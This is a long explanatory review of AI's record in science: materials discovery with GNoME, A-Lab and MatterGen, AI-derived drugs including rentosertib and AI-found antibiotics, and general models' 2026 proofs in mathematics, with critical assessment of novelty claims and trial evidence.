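DFT is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal, so Google DeepMind's GNoME, a narrow system, uses a neural network to select the ones worth calculating. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network represents a crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and lines joining neighbouring atoms. The network passes numbers along the lines to estimate the crystal's total energy.

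The researchers first trained the network on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results. They then generated more than a billion candidates, mainly by replacing some of the elements in known crystals, and ran DFT on those the network rated most promising. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process for six rounds. The share of tested candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

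All 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with the compounds in earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained stable when they were also compared with one another. These raised the number of known or predicted stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000.

GNoME's own results were only predictions that certain crystals would be stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of these crystals, which is good evidence that the method finds real compounds. However, the laboratories did this without GNoME, so those 736 crystals don't count as advances that depended on it.

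### Are the predicted crystals new and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined samples of GNoME's output and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. They picked ten stable entries at random and found that each had a structure closely related to that of a known crystal. About 11% of the stable entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, some of which exist only in minute quantities.

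Their most important objection concerns disorder. DFT calculations normally assign each position in a crystal to one element. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a solid mixture of their chlorides. Heat favours random arrangements because there are many more of them than ordered ones. GNoME contains many compounds in which nearly identical metals, such as terbium and samarium, occupy separate positions. A laboratory that tried to make one of these compounds would probably get a random mixture with an already known structure.

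The problem could affect a large share of the database. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that 86% of a subset of 45,195 GNoME structures contain at least two metals with atoms similar enough in size that they might mix. Similar size does not guarantee mixing, so the share affected is probably lower.

*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, published by 404 Media, reports that Google DeepMind stood by all the paper's claims. The company pointed to the hundreds of crystals that laboratories had made independently, and said it had deliberately put new elements into known structures. That is a fair reply to part of the criticism, since changing the elements can change a crystal's properties, but it does not address the criticisms about disorder or usefulness.

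Cheetham and Seshadri do see value in a longer list. They had earlier studied breakthroughs such as lithium-ion batteries and found that most came from exploring compounds chemists already knew, so more compounds should mean more chances of a breakthrough. But Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals already on record, and that predicting properties might be more useful than adding millions of compounds.

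### A-Lab and the dispute over its crystals

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Models trained on published recipes choose the starting powders and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours, and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Other models identify the compounds in the product from the X-ray pattern. If the target makes up less than half of the product, a program uses the reactions seen so far to propose another recipe. A-Lab's language models were trained specifically on chemical recipes, so it is a set of narrow systems connected to robots, with no general model controlling them.

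The researchers originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined these and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They judged about two-thirds to be known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. They also found the automatic analysis unreliable. It adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one, but different crystals can produce almost the same pattern. A good match is therefore weak evidence of a new compound until researchers have ruled out the known compounds that could also explain it.

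In a January 2026 correction, the A-Lab team said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. The amended total is 36 compounds from 57 targets.

The correction removes the most exciting claim, and the remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as success. A-Lab's developers accept a partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) found that 22 of the 35 A-Lab products it examined had disordered relatives that chemists had already reported, which supports the critics on novelty. The automation was still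 impressive. The robots tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and the team traced 11 of the 17 clear failures to slow reactions. Regrinding and reheating samples by hand produced two more of the targets.

### MatterGen and design for a chosen property

Microsoft's MatterGen, also a narrow system, addresses the complaint that a crystal can be stable without being useful. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually changes their types, their positions and the shape of the repeating block until they form a plausible crystal. With extra training, it can aim for a chosen property, such as stiffness.

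Researchers made one of its suggestions, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured a resistance to compression within 20% of the prediction, according to *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025). This went one step further than A-Lab by measuring a predicted property. But *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that chemists first made a disordered form of the same compound in 1971. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the predicted stiffness than for the discovery of a new material.

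### What happens when laboratories test predictions

Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and heated some of the samples for another week. Only eight compounds formed in a predicted structure or another ordered one, and three of those were already in the literature. Three others were new by a strict standard. One contained gadolinium, platinum and germanium, and the other two contained platinum and silicon with either titanium or zirconium. Ten other samples appeared to be disordered versions of the predicted crystal, although X-ray results were inconclusive for three of them. Another eleven separated into several compounds.

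The paper also reviews earlier attempts, whose results vary enormously:

| Predicted compounds | Attempted | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida test | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| A-Lab | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| One well-understood chemical family (Gautier and colleagues) | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulfides and selenides (Narayan and colleagues) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
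| Database targets (Prein and colleagues) | 16 | 7 | 1 |

The best result came from conventional calculations. Gautier and colleagues restricted their search to compounds with a particular number of electrons, for which chemists have a good sense of what is stable. Most of their successes were predicted to be stable by a wide margin. By contrast, 14 of the 31 Florida targets that appeared in more than one database were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

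Researchers can also find a new crystal when the prediction is wrong. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, reports that a team used AI predictions to choose six targets and found one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Di Gianluca and colleagues say this crystal was not what the team had predicted.

AI may be more useful for removing bad candidates than for adding new ones. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow system trained to estimate the chance of disorder from a compound's formula. The Florida team combined its scores with the database energies and another learned model's check that the atoms' vibrations would not distort the crystal. Eleven of the 34 targets passed all three tests. Eight of the eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team chose these criteria after seeing the results,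 so the success rate will probably be lower on new compounds, but the filters take very little computation to apply.

### Compared with ordinary computational screening

Chemists were predicting new crystals by computer long before GNoME. A standard method, ion exchange, takes a known crystal and replaces some of its ions with similar ones. Szymanski and Bartel used each of several methods to generate 500 candidates that were missing from the Materials Project, then checked their stability with DFT. Ion exchange produced the highest share of stable candidates, at 9.2%. The share was 3.0% for MatterGen, or 5.4% when it was trained on more data, and 1.4% for randomly putting elements into known structures.

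But ion exchange can only reuse known structures. The AI generators were better at proposing new ones and, given enough training data, at hitting some target properties. Using a neural network to discard unpromising candidates improved every method. GNoME's success rate of over 80% can't be compared with these figures, because its network had already filtered the candidates. GNoME relied heavily on substitution to generate its candidates, so its main advance over ordinary screening was in ranking them.

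That advance produced a much longer list, but probably few materials that laboratories would not otherwise have had by now. Before GNoME, ordinary calculations had already added about 28,000 stable crystals to the 20,000 known from experiments. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, attempting those 28,000 would take about 23 years, and attempting GNoME's 381,000 would take more than 300. A longer list is more useful to someone searching for a particular property. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier search, though these too were predictions. GNoME also owes much to public data. According to Berkeley Lab, the Materials Project spent a decade developing the data and methods used to train GNoME.

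### General models in the laboratory

A general model can direct experiments by reading papers, choosing a procedure and sending instructions to robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes ChemAgents, a system in which the general language model Llama-3.1-70B controls a robotic chemistry laboratory. The system has made chemicals and improved reaction conditions without step-by-step human direction, including in work on light-driven reactions. Stanford HAI concludes that such systems cannot yet reliably carry out a whole research project. But Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and today's general models are far more capable.

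IFP names three start-ups, Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI, that want to connect general models to automated laboratories. It says the most sophisticated platforms of this kind also use narrow scientific models. General models already help in a more modest way with ordinary research. The Florida team used several versions of Anthropic's Claude to write analysis code, run X-ray analyses as instructed and search the literature, but people chose the targets and made the final interpretations.

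Automated laboratories can also improve known materials. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes SPINBOT, which varied ten aspects of how it prepared solar cells made from perovskites, a well-known class of crystals. In measurements, the resulting cells converted more than 23% of the energy in light into electricity. A better way to make a known material may be easier to bring to market than a new compound.

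### A disowned study of productivity

In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. For a few months, the paper had seemed to provide the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research in industry. Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* describes how Toner-Rodgers analysed the gradual introduction of an AI tool to about a thousand scientists at an unnamed American company. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials. A staggered introduction would have been a strong design, but outsiders could not check the data because the company was anonymous. The 44% figure should not count as evidence of any effect.

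### Is any AI-found material in commercial use?

None of the studies of GNoME, MatterGen, A-Lab or the Florida compounds reports a material on sale. Companies often keep the composition of their products secret, so an AI-found material could be in use without a published account. GNoME and A-Lab are also only three years old, and three years is a short time to find a use for a new compound, learn to make it cheaply and persuade manufacturers to switch.

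## Has AI produced medicines that work in people?

At least one AI system has helped find a treatment that saves lives, although the drug was already on the market. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI looked for existing drugs that might help patients with Covid-19. They searched a knowledge graph, a network of facts about genes, diseases and drugs that was built partly by using software to extract information from scientific papers, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients offered baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who had usual care alone. Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system, so AI probably brought this use forward by months rather than years.

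A newly invented molecule has much further to go.

### From target to approved drug

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then make variants of it until one is potent, reasonably safe and easy for the body to absorb, and this becomes the drug candidate. After safety tests in animals, researchers run phase 1 trials to look for side effects and a tolerable dose, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether the drug helps patients, and phase 3 trials test it on hundreds or thousands more.

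The trial figures below come from a survey by BIO, an American trade group, covering 2011–2020. The figures for earlier stages are rougher industry estimates.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5–5 years | About 50% | Yes, to 12–18 months at one company |
| Animal safety tests | About 1 year | About 70% | Not noticeably |
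| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Not noticeably |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Not noticeably |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Not noticeably |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Not noticeably |

About 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval (the product of the last four pass rates). The biggest loss is in phase 2, often because the target matters less in patients than in mice. Designing molecules faster doesn't prevent these failures, but if AI could double the phase 2 pass rate by choosing better targets, the same number of phase 1 trials would produce twice as many medicines.

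### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best test so far of whether AI can both choose a drug target and design a molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and the older drugs slow the scarring without reversing it.

Insilico used a program called PandaOmics to find the target. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that PandaOmics learned from patients' genetic and metabolic data and from text such as scientific reports and trial results. Part of it uses transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The developers trained it on data up to a fixed date and had it predict promising targets from that point. They kept only the suggested proteins that a small molecule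 could plausibly block and that rivals had not already claimed. Among the kinases and receptors, two families of signalling proteins, the top suggestion was TNIK, a kinase that few researchers had considered for this disease.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to block TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, Chemistry42 worked from the structure of the part of TNIK where the drug would bind. The molecules had to form a hydrogen bond at one specific point and fill a deep, water-repelling pocket nearby. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones and helped refine them. PandaOmics and Chemistry42 are both narrow systems, even though one of them learned partly from text.

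*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, by Feng Ren and colleagues (2024), reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time at 2.5 to 4 years, and the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts it at 3 to 5 years, so AI saved between one and three and a half years. Such estimates depend on which work is counted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics objected to an earlier, widely quoted timeline for AI-designed molecules against the protein DDR1 because it left out the time spent developing the model. Leaving that time out is reasonable for estimating how long the next project will take, but less reasonable for measuring how long the whole effort took. Insilico says its projects now take 12 to 18 months on average and that it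 makes only 60 to 200 molecules for each.

### What the phase 2a trial found

After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with only 17 or 18 patients in each group. They mainly wanted to check safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

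Average capacity rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL, so an effect of this size would be valuable. But the *Nature Medicine* paper on the trial gives 95% ranges for the change of 10.9 to 185.9 mL in the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL in the placebo group. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the difference between the groups anywhere from about −10 to 250 mL. The drug probably helped, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

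Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose (67%) completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the standard drugs. *TechBio 3.0* calls the safety record favourable because the highest-dose group had no serious side effects that doctors attributed to the drug. In trials, a "serious" side effect is roughly one that kills, disables or puts someone in hospital, so a drug without any could still disappoint in longer use if a third of patients stop taking it. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, though patients on 60 mg reported improvements in coughing.

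Insilico began a phase 3 trial in July 2026. It skipped the larger phase 2b trial that would usually come first (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). The phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, which should show whether the improvement is real and lasts. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects first results by December 2029 and possible approval by September 2030.

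Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so on that timetable the whole process will take almost 11 years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that once a candidate is ready, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If the drug works, AI could still deserve credit for more than the few years saved in design, because without PandaOmics it might have taken much longer for anyone to try blocking TNIK in these patients.

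### How an AI screen for antibiotics works

Antibiotics are a good test for AI because the first experiment is simple. Researchers put a molecule in a dish of bacteria and see whether the bacteria grow. In 2020 an MIT team led by James Collins used this experiment to find halicin, and the team's approach has become a standard method.

1. The team tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli*. Of these, 120 (about 5%) stopped it growing.
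2. They trained a neural network on the results. The network represents each molecule as a graph, as GNoME does with crystals, and estimates the probability that the molecule stops growth.
3. They had the network score about 6,000 other molecules, mostly drugs that companies had developed for other diseases.
4. They tested the 99 with the highest scores, and 51 of them worked. Of the 63 with the lowest scores, only two did.
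5. They looked among the successes for molecules that were unlike existing antibiotics and unlikely to be toxic. Results from each round of tests can also go back into the training data.

Halicin, which scientists had earlier studied as a possible diabetes drug, stood out in the last step. It killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in dishes and cleared two infections in mice. The team then had the network score more than 107 million molecules from an online catalogue. They tested 23, and eight worked against bacteria.

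A success rate of 52% instead of 5% is a tenfold improvement, but the team did not compare the network's choices with a good chemist's. The network's clearest advantage is that it could search 107 million molecules, which no chemist could do. It is a narrow system and is cheap to train.

### From halicin to invented molecules

In 2023, the same approach led to abaucin, which kills *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections, while sparing most other bacteria. Abaucin controlled a wound infection in mice. Like halicin, it was an existing molecule.

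In 2025 the MIT group used generative models to invent molecules. The models proposed more than 36 million, and other networks scored them for antibacterial activity and toxicity. The team made 24, of which seven had selective antibacterial activity. The best two were NG1, which reduced gonorrhoea infections in mice, and DN1, which cleared mouse skin infections caused by MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium.

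None of these four molecules had been through a human trial as an antibiotic when the 2025 work came out, five years after halicin. Part of the reason is money, a problem that a better search method does not solve. Doctors sensibly keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to them, but this leaves companies with few sales to pay for trials.

AI-designed viruses have got further than any of these molecules. When antibiotics fail, doctors sometimes use phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In October 2026 researchers announced what they described as the first treatment of a patient with AI-designed phages, according to a *New York Times* story summarised in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The scientist who co-created CRISPR isn’t ruling out engineered babies someday*. One patient is not enough to show that the designed phages work better than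 natural ones.

### What did the deciding work in the leading drugs?

Companies use the phrase "AI-designed" loosely, and the new molecule with the best trial results was designed more through physics simulation than machine learning. That molecule, zasocitinib, treats plaque psoriasis by blocking TYK2, a protein in the immune system. It had to block TYK2 without also blocking closely related proteins, which would cause side effects. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger calculated how tightly each proposed molecule would bind by simulating the movements of the atoms in the molecule, the protein and the surrounding water. Chemists used the results to decide which molecules to make. In December 2025 Takeda, which had bought the drug, announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and that the company would apply for approval.

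Finding zasocitinib's target, the protein TYK2, did not require AI. Genetic studies had already linked TYK2 to psoriasis, and in 2022 US regulators approved Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, a rival drug that acts on the same part of the protein. Zasocitinib therefore counts as an advance from AI only to the extent that it improves on deucravacitinib.

| Drug | Disease | Stage | What did the deciding work |
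|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | Covid-19 | Approved for this use in the US in 2022 | Machine learning helped to pick the new use; chemists had designed the drug years earlier |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Succeeded in phase 3 in 2025 | Physics-based simulation and chemists |
| RLY-2608 | Breast cancer | Entered phase 3 in 2025 | Physics-based simulation of how the target protein moves, then laboratory screening and chemists |
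| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Entered phase 3 in 2026 | Machine learning for the target and for the first designs; chemists for refinement |

Rentosertib is the only new molecule for which machine learning played the decisive role, and it is the one that still has little evidence from patients.

Several other drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe in phase 2 but relieved neither itching nor inflammation, so the molecule worked as designed but its target was probably the wrong one. The British company Exscientia dropped its cancer drug EXS-21546 in 2023 after deciding that a safe and effective dose would be hard to find. Recursion, an American company that uses machine learning to compare microscope images of healthy and diseased cells, chose an existing molecule, REC-994, to treat a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. An early trial showed signs of benefit,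 but longer follow-up did not confirm them, and Recursion stopped the programme in 2025.

Failures like these are normal in drug development. They suggest that AI companies, like other drug developers, are held back because results in cells and mice poorly predict how a drug will work in patients.

### Do AI-derived drugs pass more trials?

The usual evidence is a 2024 study by Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They counted drugs from AI companies that had finished each phase by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 (88%) had succeeded, far above the industry average of 52% reported by BIO, but only four of ten had succeeded in phase 2.

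The phase 1 result is unlikely to be pure luck, because with 24 drugs the plausible range for the success rate is about 68% to 97%, all above the average. AI may well be good at avoiding molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly, since there is plenty of data on both. But the sample included old drugs with a new use, which people had often already taken safely, and that makes phase 1 much easier. A small company that depends on one or two drugs also has a strong reason to call a phase 1 trial a success and continue, while a large one might drop the drug.

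Ten drugs are far too few to judge AI's success rate in phase 2. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could be much worse than average or more than twice as good. Buntz describes 40% as roughly the normal rate, while BIO's figure is 29%, so whether four in ten is average or above average depends on which figure one uses.

If AI raised only the phase 1 pass rate, to 88%, the share of drugs that go from phase 1 to approval would rise from 8% to about 13%. That assumes the extra drugs would do as well as the others after phase 1, which they might not, because a safe molecule can still do nothing for the patient. The count also stops in 2023. Insilico alone now reports 31 candidates, 13 of them with permission for human trials, so a repeat of the study would include more drugs.

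### Jennifer Doudna's doubts

Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, gave a sceptical view in a Bloomberg interview published on 24 June 2026, *Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna*. The title is blunter than her remarks. She expects AI to make discovery more efficient, but argues that scientists cannot "simulate our way to an understanding of the human body" or avoid certain kinds of testing. Better models will need more and better data, and there is a lot left to measure. According to the interview, about 40% of the genes in a typical bacterial cell have no known function. Doudna also said that, in her laboratory's experience, chatbots were not innovating.

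When asked a month later whether she had changed her mind, Doudna called AI "an incredible tool" that speeds up scientists' work but does not replace them (transcript in *Jennifer Doudna*, 2026).

The record mostly supports Doudna's point about testing. Rentosertib's developers saved a few years at the start, but the rest will take about a decade, and biologists have yet to see a rise in early drug research after AlphaFold 2. But the lack of cures so far is weak evidence about what AI will eventually do. Doudna and her colleagues published their method for cutting DNA with CRISPR in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. When Emily Chang asked Doudna in the June interview whether the promise of CRISPR had been overstated, she answered that "we're just early". The same could be said of AI-designed drugs, most of which are younger than CRISPR was when its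 first treatment was approved.

Doudna's remark about chatbots may be going out of date faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that nobody yet knows what the system does. The announcement set off a dispute among scientists, and the system is a long way from being a treatment.

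Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is far more optimistic than Doudna. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told investors in the company's planned share sale that AI could cure cancer within a decade, and that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible. If an AI system picked a perfect target today, developing a candidate drug took 18 months, animal tests took a year, and trials and review took the usual ten and a half years, patients would get the drug at roughly the end of 2039. A cure by 2036 would require either drugs that are already in or close to trials, or regulators moving as fast as they did for HIV.

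## What have general models proved in mathematics and computer science?

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in medicine, partly because proofs need no clinical trials and computers can check even very long ones in about a day. In 2026, general models helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Only two years earlier, the best-known AI successes in mathematics came from specialised systems working on problems set for school students.

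### The specialised systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) pairs a small language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry. The program derives everything it can from a diagram. If this doesn't solve the problem, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program tries again. Google DeepMind trained the model from scratch on 100 million computer-generated proofs, so the system is narrow. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

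AlphaProof, from the same company, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It learned by attempting millions of problems and keeping the proofs that passed Lean's checks. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems in the Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Some problems took them up to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six. A version of Gemini, Google's general model, had translated AlphaProof's practice problems into Lean.

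FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) are combined systems that write and score programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 and matched it in 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert who put in the time might have found any one of these results. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work through dozens of problems in different areas.

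### A model proposes and a checker decides

All these systems make guesses and test them, and Lean makes the test very strict. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "a is even" means that a = k + k for some whole number k. Given a = k + k and b = m + m, the model has to supply a number whose double is a + b. If it proposes k × m, Lean rejects the step and returns an error message, which the model can use in its next attempt. If it proposes k + m, Lean confirms that (k + m) + (k + m) equals a + b and accepts the proof.

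This loop can turn a low success rate into a high one. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, then 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct proof, and checking them in Lean will identify it. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read about 1,000 attempts to find one that worked. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

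The loop depends on a lot of human work. Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have translated into Lean over many years. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants spent days translating the prime number theorem, which is more than a century old, because later users can build on every intermediate result. People also have to check that each new theorem is stated as intended, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

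### The main results of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. The table lists the results that have drawn the most attention since July.

| Result | Month | Who and what found it | Was the model public? | Reported effort |
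|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian conjecture is false | July | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Ran during a football match |
| Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, with an outside force | September | OpenAI agents | No | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | October | OpenAI's AI | Unclear | — |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | November | A start-up's research system running an Anthropic model | No | Third day of a run |
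| Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, with no outside force | November | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge with heavy AI help | Unclear | — |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Alpöge with Claude | Unclear | About six weeks |
| New attack on some lattice problems, and support for the security of others | November | Claude | No | — |

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture using a model that had been on general release for a few weeks. The conjecture claimed that if a map is built from polynomials and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can always undo it. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, and anyone can check it with algebra. Several independent mathematicians have verified this one, according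 to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density,

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the velocity and p the pressure (divided by density). The second term on the left describes the flow carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate it. The term with ν is viscosity, which smooths motion out, and f is any outside force. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether concentration could ever beat viscosity so badly that the speed became infinite in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

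OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid's motion can break down even when the outside force on it is smooth. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up as it shrinks. The fluid's total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, since an infinite outside force would have made the problem trivial. In the agents' construction, the huge terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force left over is smooth.

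The company began training the model on 28 August 2026 and set it to work on 1 September. It asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and proved that their solutions can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and passed useful ideas between groups. The solution took 2.7 million messages, some of them from the winning group. GPT-6 Astra, a public model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

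OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost $6.5 million.

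On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, released a proof that the blowup can happen without any outside force. This result is stronger than OpenAI's because the version OpenAI solved allows the outside force, f, to be zero. Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that the proof has a computer-checkable version.

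### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places every zero of this function on a single line, where the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros control how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below a trillion at 37.6 billion and is wrong by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis holds, the error stays roughly that small, close to the square root of the range, however far one counts.

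General models went from partial results on the Riemann hypothesis to a full proof in about three months. Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November. The proof builds on an argument that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier analogue. Alpöge steered Claude to the right setting, and by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

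The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four tests that it passed within a day:

1. The statement is right. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reproduced the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
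4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they depend on no extra assumptions.

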